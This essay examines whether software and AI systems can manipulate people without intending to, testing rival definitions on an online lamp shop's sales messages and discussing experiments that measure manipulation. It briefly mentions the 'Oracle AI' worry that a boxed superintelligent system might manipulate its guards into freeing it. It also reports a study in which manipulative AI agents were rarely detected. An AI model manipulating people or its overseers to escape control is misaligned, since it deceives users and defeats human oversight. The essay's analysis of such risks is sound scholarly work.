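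| Extra payments due to panic | Extra payments due to popularity | Basket line's sales without the panic | Would it still beat the free-returns line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 61 | No |
| 1 | 5 | 65 | Yes |

With the split in the top row, the line is on the screen because it panics people. With the split in the bottom row, it would have won without the panic, but the panic still earns it some extra showings, because it brings in one more payment in every 100 and the software shows better-selling lines more often. Pepp and colleagues require only that the tendency be part of the explanation, so in a system that keeps adjusting to its scores, almost any panic that raises sales will meet their condition to some degree.

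A real by-product has no effect on the score. Suppose a feed keeps showing a man storm videos because he watches them to the end, and they make him so anxious that he buys useless flood insurance from a company unconnected to the feed. The feed may have manipulated him into watching, but on this condition it didn't manipulate him into buying insurance. That seems right, since his purchase is as accidental as Daniel's craving. If the feed's owner bought the insurer and added its sales to the algorithm's score, the answer would change once those sales began to affect which videos he saw.

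The software selected the basket line partly because it frightens people regardless of how many lamps are in stock. A critic could still argue that the software selected for fear but not for bypassing judgement, since justified fear would sell lamps just as well. The fact that this fear is unjustified would then seem as irrelevant to the selection as the colour of the balls. But there are two thousand lamps in the warehouse, so a line that frightened people only when stock was low would have frightened nobody and sold no extra lamps. If the lamps really had been running out, an accurate warning might have sold as many and this reply wouldn't work, but the customers' fear would then have been reasonable anyway.

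We could also avoid the problem by loosening the condition, requiring only that the line is there because it changes what people do, and that it happens to do so by bypassing their judgement. This makes the condition easier to apply but gives worse results. Suppose the free-returns line wins because it informs people, but one compulsive shopper buys whenever she sees the word "free". The line manipulates her under the looser condition but not under the original, which excludes the case because the line's tendency to set off compulsions has little to do with why it is there. The paper's summary supports the stricter reading, since it requires that the tendency to have "this kind of influence" help to explain the behaviour.

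### A harmful line on its first day

The basket line could panic the first customer who saw it as badly as the thousandth, but its effect on earlier customers can't explain why the first one saw it, because there were none. Ruth Millikan, whom Buller quotes, holds that a thing has a function only if selection favoured its ancestors for what they did. On that view, the line had no function on its first day unless it had such ancestors.

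A text generator's line about other shoppers may well have a function the first time the generator produces it. The generator learns from human writing, which includes a great deal of sales copy, and phrases about other shoppers are presumably common in sales copy because they sell. If the generator produced the line by imitating those phrases, the line inherited their function, much as a newborn zebra's stripes have a function before they have deterred any flies. This argument requires some evidence about where the line came from, and it doesn't cover a new trick that the generator found by chance.

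Many systems also choose a new message because of how similar messages performed. Sharely may never have shown Alice that advertisement after those photos, but it chose the combination because people like her had responded to similar ones. The condition's phrase about others relevantly like Y covers the new user, and we can treat a new message the same way if it belongs to a kind that has worked before.

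The purpose of the trials can explain why the customer saw some untested line, but not why she saw one that causes panic. If the trials exist to find whatever sells, as someone might argue, then everything the software tries has that purpose from the start, including the free-returns line.

For a truly new trick, it seems best to say that the first customer was unlucky rather than manipulated. This holds only briefly, because the line's effects start to explain its presence as soon as the software uses the first results to decide what to show next. Whether or not the line counts as manipulation, she can still complain that the company experimented on her without checking what it was showing her.

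### Systems whose outputs are hard to explain

Graff thinks Pepp and colleagues' suggestion moves in the right direction, but objects that we often can't explain the outputs of complex learning systems such as deep neural networks. If we can't say why Sharely showed Alice what it did, we can't say whether the condition holds. Graff doesn't think Sharely's owner should escape criticism just because nobody can explain how its algorithm works.

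One reply is that the condition concerns what explains the output, whether or not anyone knows the explanation. A murder has a culprit even if the police never find one. This reply defends the definition, but it is little use to a regulator, who needs to know the explanation to apply the condition.

A better reply is that the condition doesn't require a detailed explanation. We can know that zebras have stripes because stripes deter flies, even though we may not know which genes produce the stripes and researchers don't yet fully understand why flies avoid them. Similarly, if engineers trained a network to increase clicks, and it now shows a certain sequence of posts because such sequences got clicks, we know roughly why it shows that sequence without tracing the network's calculations. Graff explains Sharely's behaviour in this way.

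Sharely is simpler than a real platform, though. Graff notes that real platforms tend to use separate algorithms for recommendations, searches and advertisements, and probably combine them with settings chosen by staff, advertisers' preferences and some human curation. An advertisement might follow a party photo because the network learnt that showing the two together is effective, or because the ticket seller had paid to reach people of Alice's age that evening. The condition allows for several causes, but someone still has to show that the effect on users is one of them.

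On Graff's own account, we need to know only whether a company took a predictable and avoidable risk with its users' autonomy, so we don't have to explain the outputs. He compares that risk to asbestos, since we can blame whoever exposed people to asbestos without knowing which of them will develop cancer. This may be the better way to decide whether Sharely's owner did wrong. But Graff deliberately leaves open whether the influence is manipulation, so his account can't replace a condition meant to help settle that question.

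His objection is strongest when applied to the by-product problem. A rough explanation is that Sharely showed Alice the advertisement because people like her click on it after seeing photos of their friends at parties. This leaves out why they click. The photos may make them too miserable to think properly, or may remind them that they enjoy going out. Only the first would make the advertisement manipulative, but Sharely's click records would be the same in both cases.

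## Comparing the tests on one system and choosing among them

Answering three questions settles most of the disagreement over whether a message manipulates. The first, which is roughly Marcia Baron's test, is whether someone at the company wants the message to sell and does not care whether it informs customers or frightens them. The second, Tarsney's test, is whether the message tends to move customers away from what they would endorse if they were informed and unhurried. The third is whether the message is on the screen partly because it gets people to buy without using their judgement, which is the test Pepp and colleagues propose in their chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022).

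Each of these three facts can hold without the others, so there are eight combinations. The table gives an example of each from the website of the lamp company, which now also sells smoke alarms. "Yes" means the account counts the message as manipulation. The last column applies Klenk's definition, on which manipulation is influence that aims at a goal by means not chosen to reveal reasons.

| Message | How it came about and what it does | Intention | Dependence | Function | Indifference |
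|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basket line, by order | An analyst warns the sales director that the line may be rushing people into lamps they regret, as it is. He asks nothing further and orders it for every lamp page because it sells. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Red clock | A manager adds a flashing clock to panic customers and never checks the sales. Nobody panics, but some people think a clock comes with the lamp, and buy it. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
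| Smoke alarms, by order | After the same warning, the director orders the basket line for the smoke-alarm page. It rushes people, but most of them have no alarm at home and would want one on reflection. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Hurry!" banner | A manager puts it up to panic customers. It changes nobody's choice. | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Basket line, by trial | The software finds the line and keeps it because panic sells lamps. Most of the people it sways regret buying. No employee has looked. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
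| Wrong date | A clerk misreads the calendar and writes that the sale ends tonight. The published terms say Sunday. People rush, and regret it. | No | Yes | No | No |
| Smoke alarms, by trial | The software finds the basket line for the smoke-alarm page, with the same welcome result and nobody looking. | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recycling notice | The law requires a line about a recycling fee. It informs a few people and nobody regrets reading it. | No | No | No | No |

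The intention column would be different under Noggle's 1996 account, which requires an attempt to lead the customer astray. The director makes no such attempt, since he wants sales and would rather not know how he gets them. The remaining cases are the red clock and the banner, the two messages that frightened nobody.

### Combinations that are rare or don't last

The red clock case has to be contrived. If a manager wants to panic customers and her message does panic them, she normally chose it because it tends to cause panic, so the function column also gets a "yes". Pepp and colleagues allow for this, writing that in some cases the likely effect helps to explain the message through someone's desire for that effect.

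An intention can fail to explain the effect either because the manager is wrong about what her message does, as she is with the clock and the banner, or because the message would have appeared whatever she wanted. Suppose the manufacturer's contract obliges the shop to print "Limited edition" beside a lamp, and the manager is delighted because she expects it to alarm people. Her delight plays no part in why the words are there. But it is doubtful that she intends the alarm, since she only hopes for it and does nothing to bring it about.

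Other combinations are common but short-lived. If the software starts testing different closing dates and the wrong one sells best, that date will stay up because of its effect, and the clerk's mistake will have become similar to the basket line. The basket line found by trial also changes when the director hears the analyst's warning and decides to keep it. Anyone judging a live system should therefore state the period the judgement covers.

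### The messages that divide the accounts

The basket line found by trial is manipulation on every account in the table except the intention account. Suppose a rival shop uses the same words, but its copywriter chose them to frighten people. A customer of each shop buys a lamp and regrets it. On an intention account, only the rival's customer was manipulated, although each woman would have to read the company's emails to find out whether she had been.

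A defender of intention can reply that this is normal. Two men may have identical bruises, one from a slate that slid off a roof and the other from a slate that somebody threw, but only the second man was assaulted. The reply works well against a pure dependence account but less well against a function account, because a loose slate falls whether or not anyone is underneath. The basket line is on the screen because of its effect on people, so a fairer comparison would be a roof that dropped more slates the more people it hit.

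Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt, in another chapter of the same volume, argue that much online manipulation happens without anyone planning it. Recommendation algorithms amplify whatever already holds people's attention, and users supply the material with their own clicks, so to some extent they manipulate themselves. The lamp shop works the same way, since this week's customers see the basket line because it worked on last week's customers. On this view, a malicious person who joins in is taking advantage of the process more than controlling it.

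Cappuccio and colleagues also think the unintended kind is harder to eliminate, because platforms can learn to recognise and block organised trolls, but nobody can anticipate everything a learning system might do by itself on a planetary scale. This is a good reason to look for harmful influence where there is no culprit, but a weaker reason to call that influence manipulation, since a defender of the intention test could accept all of these facts and use another word.

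The wrong date, like the chatbot's wrong opening hours, is manipulative only on the dependence account, and most people would call it a mistake. The dependence verdict still leads to a sensible fix, correcting the date. But a company with three hundred flagged messages would want to know which ones will come back after it deletes them.

When the software finds the basket line for the smoke-alarm page, the line is manipulation on the function and indifference accounts but not on the other two. The dependence account's verdict that it isn't manipulation is appealing, since the buyers wanted to be safe from fire and now are safer. Renzo might object that they bought for a bad reason, because fear of losing an alarm to a stranger has nothing to do with fire. Many buyers wouldn't mind that. If the company sold only smoke alarms, it would be hard to justify spending public money to stop it from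 using the line.

But the company also sells lamps. The software shows the same line on both pages and gets the same score for each payment, yet the result is welcome for smoke alarms and unwelcome for lamps, only because the products differ. An inspector who cleared the software after looking at the smoke-alarm page would have learned almost nothing about its effect on lamp buyers. The function verdict is more useful to her because it concerns how the software gets its sales, so it also applies to the next product.

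### Five answers to technological influence

The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five ways to respond to a system that influences people manipulatively without the kind of intent a human would have. Here is how each applies to the basket line.

1. Manipulation requires no intention or other state of mind, so the line can manipulate.
2. Manipulation requires intent, so the line does not manipulate, whatever else may be wrong with it.
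3. Manipulation in the full sense requires intent, but the line manipulates in a looser sense, or exerts what the philosopher Sven Nyholm calls "manipulation-like" influence.
4. Manipulation is influence that shows no concern for how it works, so the line manipulates in the full sense. This is Klenk's answer.
5. The line is manipulative because of its designer, who need not have meant it to be. It is enough that she did not take sufficient care to prevent it.

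According to the encyclopedia, many readers will probably dislike both of the simple answers, which are to drop intention altogether or to insist on it. It cites Pepp and colleagues for the looser sense. Their chapter describes that option, but they prefer to revise the concept so that a manipulator needs no intention, which is closer to the first answer.

Judging the basket line by the designer's care is attractive because it gives us someone to complain to. But suppose one engineer connects the software without a thought, while another spends a month filtering out lines about time and stock and has colleagues read the rest, and the basket line reaches customers in both shops. The customers see the same words and panic in the same way, yet by this test the line is manipulative only in the first shop. The difference in care is a reasonable basis for judging the engineers, but it is strange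 to classify the same sentence differently because of it.

Yoldaş defends a related view in *When Does Influence Become Manipulation?*, which is about computational propaganda. Such propaganda uses algorithms and automation to spread misleading material on social media, often with no identifiable agent behind a given message. Yoldaş suggests thinking of manipulation as "intentional but careless influence". Whether this covers the basket line depends on how specific the intention has to be. If a general aim of selling lamps is enough, the line qualifies, but so does a lot of clumsy advertising. If the company has to intend this particular influence, the line doesn't qualify until someone reads the analyst's warning.

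### Revising the concept, or speaking loosely

Pepp and colleagues begin with "Oracle AI", a proposal for making a superintelligent system safe by letting it only answer questions. One worry is that the system might use its answers to manipulate people into setting it free, for instance by getting someone to fall in love with it. Philosophers have not settled whether such a system would have beliefs and intentions, but the people guarding it would not want to wait for them to do so before deciding whether to worry about manipulation.

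Pepp and colleagues ask what "manipulation" means now, but also what we legitimately need the concept for and which version would best serve those needs. They take this "ameliorative" approach from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. One need they identify is to prevent bad influence. Chance cases, such as a stranger who happens to look like your ex-partner, are too numerous and varied to be worth looking for. A source whose manipulative features persist because they work will keep influencing people, so removing it does much more good. The concept should therefore pick out such sources, as Pepp and colleagues' condition about effects does.

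They leave intention out for a different reason. If the concept included it, regulating manipulation by people would require legally binding judgements about what those people intended and believed, and such judgements are often wrong. An influence and what sustains it are generally easier to assess without bias than a mind is. A concept without intention also groups together influences that can harm people in similar ways, whether they come from a person, an institution or a machine.

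The obvious objection is that this replaces the concept people were asking about. A customer who asks whether the app manipulated her may want to know whether somebody wronged her, and she can't learn that from a definition built for preventing harm. Pepp and colleagues suspect that we have a cluster of related concepts rather than one that everybody shares. If so, they can answer that they are choosing the most useful of these concepts, not replacing a shared one. That seems fair, as long as whoever uses the revised concept says so. A regulator who finds that an app manipulates in this sense has not shown that anyone at the company intended to manipulate, and her public statements shouldn't imply that she has.

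The looser alternative keeps the concept of manipulation unchanged. Pepp and colleagues compare it to describing a crime scene as "suggesting" that a burglary took place. Nobody thinks the broken window is a witness, but it can be equally good evidence. Similarly, we might call the software manipulative without believing that it manipulates in the strict sense.

Pepp and colleagues describe two ways in which treating a machine as if it had aims could help. First, it could help us predict what the machine will do, since we often understand machines better this way. If we pretend that the shopping software wants to panic people, we will correctly expect it to replace a deleted line with another frightening one, though we might also wrongly expect it to behave better when an inspector visits. The second use is practical, since calling an algorithm manipulative opens it to criticism, and people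 start asking who built it and what rules it should follow. Pepp and colleagues warn that neither use is guaranteed to succeed. Treating a tobacco company as if it had a human mind, for example, might only confuse the people trying to regulate it.

Using the word "manipulation" loosely is fine in a conversation about an app, but it works less well in a formal complaint, because the company can agree that the word is only a figure of speech and ask what it has literally done wrong. The customer would then need a literal description, perhaps that the line stays up because it makes people fear that stock is running out when it isn't. That description is close to the revised concept.

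### Doing without a definition

Some philosophers doubt that any of these definitions could be right. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that "manipulation" is connected with many features, such as deceptiveness, pressure and shrewdness, but that none is necessary or sufficient. Cohen's 2025 book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the most sophisticated defence of this position, treats manipulation as a cluster concept held together by a metaphor. In Cohen's view, seeing an influence as manipulation means seeing it as operating a person like a mechanism.

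How well the metaphor fits depends on several features, each of which can be present to a greater or lesser degree. For the basket line, they come out roughly like this:

- **An intention to operate people like a mechanism:** absent, unless the company's general aim counts.
- **Getting into the target's head:** present, since the line works on her fears rather than on the price.
- **Exploiting a psychological vulnerability:** present.
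- **Lack of transparency:** largely present, because the screen doesn't explain why she is seeing this line.
- **Unwanted effects on the target:** present for the customers who regret buying.
- **Departure from what people expect in the situation:** weak, since shoppers are used to this sort of thing.

On this view, the basket line is a fairly strong case of manipulation, though weaker than Iago's, while the wrong date has few features of manipulation beyond its unwelcome effects and the surprise. This matches most people's reactions better than a plain yes or no. It also explains why arguments about such systems last so long, because each side can point to real features. The drawback is that Cohen finds no clear boundary between manipulative and other influence, and anyone who has to approve or reject a message needs one.

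The metaphor of working people like levers fits the software uncomfortably well. A human salesman who treats customers this way still has to imagine how they feel, while the software adjusts what it says and counts the payments, as an engineer might adjust a valve and read a gauge. It is odd that the case where people are handled most like machinery is the one that lacks intention.

Barnhill, Sophie Gibert and Cass Sunstein have more practical doubts about defining manipulation. Not all of them deny that a definition is possible, but they think important questions can be answered without one. Barnhill, who published her own definition in 2014, gives three reasons in a 2022 chapter for not asking philosophers to decide whether each online influence is manipulation. First, philosophers are unlikely to agree on a definition. Second, the decision matters little in practice, because we need to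 know whether the influence is objectionable, why, and who should do something about it. Third, a tidy definition may exclude influences that deserve attention. If manipulation had to be covert, for example, an inquiry into manipulation would leave out an advertisement that openly stirred up racial fear.

One of Barnhill's examples is Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign, which built a database of people who might vote for him and the issues they cared about most, then phoned and wrote to them about his positions on those issues. Barnhill asks us to suppose that everything in the messages was true and informative. The campaign still gave each voter a partial picture, tilted towards what that voter already liked. We have to decide how widely a voter ought to be informed before we can tell whether Noggle's or Sunstein's account counts this as manipulation. Once we have decided that, we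 already know what, if anything, was wrong with the messages, so calling them manipulative adds little.

Barnhill proposes that we identify the features of an influence that lead people to call it manipulative, and then examine those features. We can ask whether the influence is covert or misleading, whether it overloads people with information or plays on a weakness, and whether the situation calls for careful thought. The answers make it easy to find a remedy for the basket line. It hints at a shortage that doesn't exist, so the company could print the stock level beside it.

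Gibert goes further, arguing, according to the encyclopedia, that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. To show that the lamp buyer was wronged in this way, we would have to identify that right. The buyer may have a right not to be misled about stock, but every word of the line is true. If no right covers her case, Gibert's view implies that she has not suffered a wrong of this kind, which some readers will take as an objection to the view. The encyclopedia itself challenges Gibert to show that all clearly wrongful manipulation violates a right that we have independent grounds to believe in.

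Sunstein proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation, and thinks an approximate definition is enough if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), his working definition is influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". This doesn't mention intention, but the word "respect" leaves open whether intention is required. Failing to respect that capacity could mean that the line makes reflection harder, which a sentence can do without anyone intending it, or that somebody treated the customer with disrespect.

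In Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, Klenk replies to doubts of this kind by arguing that if we establish that YouTube's recommender system is manipulative, we immediately learn something about how it works and about its moral standing, and can compare it with other influences that look quite different. This holds only if we know which definition the speaker is using. Under Klenk's definition, we learn that the system didn't choose its videos to give viewers reasons, but not whether anyone is worse off for watching them.

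Barnhill's advice seems right for someone examining a single message, who can ask each question and weigh the answers. A company whose software writes several hundred lines in an afternoon would find it harder to follow. Nobody will reflect on each line, so someone has to write down a condition for rejecting one, and that condition will serve in practice as a definition of manipulation.

### Evidence about ordinary usage

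If most people thought manipulation required a manipulator with a plan, the function and dependence accounts would be proposals to change what the word means. The most relevant experiments don't settle whether most people do think this.

Dekker (2024), in *Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication*, showed people in the Netherlands a fictitious energy-saving campaign and collected 100 valid responses. The campaign told people what others do. It came from either the government or an energy supplier, with or without reasons for its goal. Leaving out the reasons made the campaign's makers seem more indifferent and more covert but did not make the campaign seem more manipulative. Across the whole sample, perceived indifference and a sense that the campaign bypassed rational thought predicted how manipulative people found it. Perceived trickery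 and covertness did not, although people often mentioned both when describing manipulation in their own words.

This gives Klenk's account some support, but not much. If indifference itself made influence seem manipulative, the version without reasons should have scored higher, but it didn't. People who already disliked the campaign may have rated it badly on everything. The sample was also small and highly educated, and every respondent could see that someone had designed the campaign to change behaviour.

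In *Manipulating Morality*, Phillips and Shaw (2015) report five studies of blame in cases where a third party leads someone to do something immoral. People put less blame on the person who did it if the third party had intended the act, but only if what happened precisely matched that intention. They did so because they saw the third party as controlling that person. A company that intended only to make sales, and caused a panic it never thought of, might therefore seem less in control of its customers than a copywriter who wanted exactly that panic. However, the studies measured blame and did not examine whether anyone was manipulated unintentionally.

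People also tend to look for a human to blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants assigned more causality and blame to a human than to an AI system even when both had made the same decision. They also saw the system's developer as a strong cause, and attributed less to the user as a result. Someone who complains that an app manipulated her may well be thinking of its makers.

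*Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy* includes a story close to the lamp shop case, in which a smartphone app influences a person's decision to eat more healthily. The researchers varied whether the influence was rational and whether the person had authorised it beforehand, but not whether anyone intended it.

Some questionnaires are worded as if manipulation had to be intended. The consumer study *Beyond Standard Defaults* asked shoppers how far they agreed that a purchase setting "was intended to manipulate my behavior". A shopper who thought the setting manipulated her by accident would have had no good way to say so.

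A direct test would be inexpensive. Researchers could show all participants the basket line and its effects, then tell half of them that a copywriter wrote it to frighten people and the other half that software found it without anyone's knowledge. They could then ask both groups whether the line manipulates customers.

### Matching the test to the purpose

It is hard to assign blame without some version of the intention account. The director who ignored a warning deserves criticism that the clerk with the calendar doesn't, although both led customers to buy lamps they regret. Baron's version suits this purpose better than Noggle's 1996 account, because under Noggle's the director could escape blame by deliberately not thinking about how the line works.

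The dependence account is more useful to someone testing a product before release, because she can compare customers' choices without knowing what anyone intended. It will also flag honest mistakes, but she wants to fix those too. To judge whether a fault will return, she also needs to know why the message was there.

A regulator has reason to prefer a function account because it identifies sources that will go on influencing people and doesn't require her to prove what anyone was thinking. Used alone, it would also classify the smoke-alarm page as manipulative. She could avoid that by acting only when a message meets both the function test and the dependence test. In the table, only the two versions of the basket line on the lamp pages meet both, and they are the ones most worth removing. But she would then need two kinds of evidence, and a company might use the lack of either as a defense.

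A customer who wants to protect herself cannot see the director's emails or the software's records. She could try to notice when something is influencing her, but the evidence for that strategy is discouraging. Bongard-Blanchy, Doublet and colleagues (2021), in *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, surveyed 406 people and found them generally aware that manipulative designs can influence their online behavior. As the title suggests, this awareness may not be enough to resist such designs.

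Manipulation by chatbots may be harder to notice. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people made financial and emotional decisions with the help of a neutral AI agent or one of two manipulative ones. For financial decisions, 87% and 79% of participants found the manipulative agents helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Only 13% and 29% mentioned, unprompted, any sign of an ulterior motive. For emotional decisions, 8% and 10% mentioned one, which did not differ significantly from the 2.5% who mentioned one for the neutral agent.

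So the customer would do better to ask about her choice than about the message. She can read what the shop publishes about the lamp, close the app and decide the next evening, which puts her roughly in Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions. The warehouse has two thousand lamps, so she can wait without missing out.

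## Measuring how a system changes people's choices

An experiment can test whether a message leads customers away from what they would endorse. As Tarsney describes it, the experiment must compare what people choose without interacting with the system, what they choose after interacting with it, and what they endorse in conditions as close to semi-ideal as researchers can arrange. Tarsney considers this unrealistic for language models at scale. Testing even one would take thousands of hours of people's time, and companies can make new variants of a model more cheaply than anyone can test them. Testing a shop's single message about one kind of purchase would take much less work.

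Suppose the lamp company starts messaging people who put a lamp in their basket and then close the app. The message reads "Your lamp is popular today". The experiment has five steps:

1. Specify the influence. The company might be testing those five words, the effect of getting any message at all, or the software that picks the words. If the software can change the wording halfway through, the experiment is about the software.
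2. Choose the baseline, which is what the comparison group gets instead.
3. Assign customers to groups at random. If customers could choose whether to get messages, the ones who most wanted a lamp might sign up, and they would have bought more lamps anyway.
4. Measure the choice, as close as possible to the point where it costs something. Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, tested manipulative designs on a fictitious trading platform and found that take-up fell distinctly once people had to pay. The lamp company should count lamps that people pay for and keep, rather than taps on the message.
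5. Estimate what informed and unhurried people endorse. A further random group sees the reviews, the stock level and the return rate, and has until the next evening to decide whether buying makes sense.

### Choosing what to compare the message with

The company could compare its message with no message, with last month's version, or with a neutral one. Suppose 22% of customers endorse buying when they are informed and have time, and the buying rates come out like this:

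| What customers get | Share who buy within a week |
|---|---|
| No message | 20% |
| A plain reminder: "You left a lamp in your basket" | 31% |
| Last month's message: "Only hours left to buy your lamp" | 38% |
| The new message: "Your lamp is popular today" | 35% |

Compared with no message, the new message raises the buying rate from just below what people endorse to well above it. Compared with last month's message, it brings the rate three points closer to what they endorse, so it looks like an improvement. Compared with the plain reminder, it adds only four points to the rate, which suggests that most of the extra sales come from contacting people and few from mentioning popularity.

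All three comparisons are correct, and which one to use depends on the decision. A regulator deciding whether the company should be messaging people needs the comparison with silence. An engineer choosing between two messages needs the comparison with last month's message. Someone who objects to the word "popular" needs the comparison with the plain reminder.

A company that uses the engineer's comparison to answer the regulator can miss a large total effect, because that comparison tests each update only against the one before it. Nine updates that each add two percentage points would raise the buying rate from 20% to 38%. But with a thousand customers in each group, a two-point difference could easily be due to chance, so every update would pass its test.

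A neutral version to compare against can be hard to find. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, randomised the cookie banners that people saw while browsing. When the design was not manipulative, people accepted all cookies more than half the time, and hiding an option behind extra clicks made them more likely to choose one that was easier to reach. But many people dismiss a banner without choosing anything. The website must then apply some default to their data, and a survey found that people were confused about what the defaults were.

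Farronato and colleagues therefore used an economic model to estimate which banner would serve people best. If people have to decide site by site, the answer was a banner that shows every option clearly and treats silence as acceptance. Many privacy campaigners would have picked the opposite default as the neutral one. (The model also implied that people would gain much more from setting their preference once in the browser, since that saves them from answering the question all day.)

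### Preferences that would have changed anyway

The easiest baseline to obtain is the same person at an earlier date. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* explains that this baseline is flawed because people change without anyone manipulating them, and many of the changes are good, as when a news service keeps its readers informed.

Suppose 10% of the app's users want a new lamp in September, and 25% of those who get messages want one in November. Suppose also that 18% of a comparison group who got no messages want a lamp by November, because the evenings have got darker. The messages then account for only 7 points of the 15-point rise.

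Although that correction is easy for one message, it is hard for a whole feed. The same paper describes attempts to estimate people's "natural shifts", or how their preferences would have changed with no recommender system. Without the feed, a person would spend the time on something else, perhaps a newspaper or a rival feed. Researchers can pay volunteers to give up an app for a month, but someone who gives it up after five years differs from someone who never had it, and her friends will still tell her what they saw there.

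What people endorse can also change, as it did for the woman with the running app. Suppose that after a year, 31% of customers who got messages endorse buying a lamp when they are informed and unhurried, compared with 22% of those who got none. If 35% of the messaged customers actually buy one, they are buying 4 points too often by their own present standard and 13 points too often by the standard they would probably have had without the messages. An experimenter who puts only one of these groups in semi-ideal conditions will find only one of these answers. Reporting both is safer than choosing between them, at least until someone has examined how the messages changed people's minds.

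### A worked example

A test of the new message against the silent baseline might have 1,000 customers in each of three groups. In the first group, which gets no message, 200 buy. In the second, which gets the message, 350 buy. In the third, which gets full information and time to think, 220 endorse buying. The message has moved the purchase rate from 2 percentage points below the endorsed rate to 13 points above it.

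With groups of this size, the 2-point gap could be due to chance, so customers left alone buy about as often as they would endorse. The 13-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

The figure of 220 is the least certain of the three, because some people drop out of an experiment that asks them to read about lamps and return the next day. If 150 of the thousand never came back, the number who would have endorsed buying could be anywhere from 220 to 370, depending on what the missing people thought. At 370, the message would have brought the purchase rate closer to the endorsed rate. The other two figures come from sales records, so dropout doesn't affect them.

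It is tempting to conclude that the message turned 150 people into buyers, but the figures don't establish this. Some customers may have bought because of the message while others, whom it annoyed, decided not to. Every customer belongs to one of four types, and the sales figures fit more than one mixture of them:

| Type of customer | If the message puts nobody off | If it puts off everyone who would have bought |
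|---|---|---|
| Buys either way | 200 | 0 |
| Buys only with the message | 150 | 350 |
| Buys only without the message | 0 | 200 |
| Never buys | 650 | 450 |

In both columns, 200 people buy without the message and 350 buy with it. The general rule is short. Write $a$ for the number who buy either way, $p$ for those who buy only with the message and $d$ for those who buy only without it. Then

$$a + d = 200, \qquad a + p = 350, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 150 + d.$$

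Since $d$ can be anything from 0 to 200, the message turned between 150 and 350 people in every thousand into buyers. Of the 350 who bought after getting it, between 43% and 100% would not have bought otherwise. If one of them complains that she bought the lamp only because of the message, the experiment can't narrow the chance that she is right beyond that 43% to 100% range.

The range would be just as wide with a million customers in each group. It exists because no customer can be observed both with and without the message, and a larger sample reduces only sampling error.

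If we assume that the message puts nobody off, which statisticians call monotonicity, then $d$ is zero and the answer is exactly 15% of users and 43% of exposed buyers. This assumption is reasonable for a mild message but risky for a pushy one. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz found that aggressive manipulative designs "generated a powerful backlash among consumers" while mild ones did not (abstract on the website Deceptive Patterns). Even a mild message like "popular" might deter someone who wants a lamp that her neighbours don't have.

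The company can check the assumption by splitting the results. Suppose half of each group are new customers and half are returning ones:

| | Buy without the message | Buy with the message |
|---|---|---|
| 500 new customers | 50 | 250 |
| 500 returning customers | 150 | 100 |

The totals are still 200 and 350, but the message has put off at least 50 of the returning customers, so monotonicity is false. It must also have turned at least 200 of the new customers into buyers, which narrows the range for the share of all users it turned into buyers from 15–35% to 20–35%. Finding no such group in any split of this kind would be weak evidence for monotonicity, because the people the message puts off might be spread evenly across every group the company checked.

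### Good averages and bad choices

The comparison with endorsed choices has the same weakness, and it matters more. Suppose the message puts nobody off, so that it adds exactly 150 buyers, all of whom would endorse buying. Suppose also that only 50 of the 200 people who buy without any message would endorse it, and that another 20 people would endorse buying but never do. The message has then improved 150 choices and made none worse. Yet the purchase rate has moved from 2 points below the endorsed rate to 13 above, because 150 of the original 200 buyers were already buying lamps they wouldn't endorse buying.

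This mixture is unlikely but consistent with the three totals. Since only about 220 people in the group would endorse buying a lamp, the totals show that at least 130 of the 350 exposed buyers bought one they wouldn't endorse, but not that the message was the reason. To establish that, the experimenter has to know what each person would endorse as well as what each person did.

A researcher could ask buyers afterwards, but people tend to defend what they have just bought. Asking them before they see the message avoids that problem, but people who have just spent an evening studying lamps may no longer choose as ordinary customers do.

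### Experiments on deceptive interfaces

In the first experiment in *The transaction test*, Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues (2026) asked 7,430 people in six European countries how much, in euros, they valued having a company protect their data. The participants later chose between two entertainment packages, one that protected their data and one that sold it. The researchers set the price difference €2.50 below the value each person had stated, so anyone who picked the package that sold their data was going against their own valuation. They earned a tenth as much for that choice as for a consistent one.

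Some participants saw a plain page and others saw one of three deceptive designs. Among people who had time to think, 38% chose inconsistently on the plain page and 47% on the deceptive ones. Replacing the information about data with three dots that people had to click raised inconsistency by 12 percentage points. An emotional sales label raised it by 6 points, and the same label with a picture matched to the person's personality raised it by 10. When each second cost participants money, 45% chose inconsistently on the plain page and 51% on the deceptive ones.

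The researchers also tried to remedy this with a screen that summarised the choice and asked people to confirm or change it. It made almost no difference, so reviewing an order is evidently a poor substitute for time and information.

In a second experiment, with 409 people in Italy, the researchers assigned the valuations themselves and paid participants the value of their package minus its price. On the plain page, 36 of 99 people chose the worse package, compared with 79 of 100 when the information was behind dots. By the same reasoning as in the lamp example, the dots caused at least 43% of people to choose the worse package and at most 64%, since the other 36% would have chosen it anyway.

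That experiment included two versions of one emotional design, with the same kind of coloured button and flattering tag. When the design promoted the worse package, 55 of 103 people chose it, compared with 22 of 107 when the design promoted the better one. A test of whether the design changes choices would flag both versions, and so would a checklist of suspect tactics. Only a comparison with people's valuations distinguishes them. This result supports Bogliacino and colleagues' complaint that the policy debate "infers manipulation from effectiveness".

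Their method counts net errors, though, so it can pass a design that harms a minority of users. Suppose 70 of 100 customers would be better off on a new phone contract, but 60 of those 70 stay on the old one out of habit. If the company makes the new contract the default and everyone ends up on it, the number on the wrong contract falls from 60 to 30. The design passes, although it has moved 30 people from the right contract to the wrong one.

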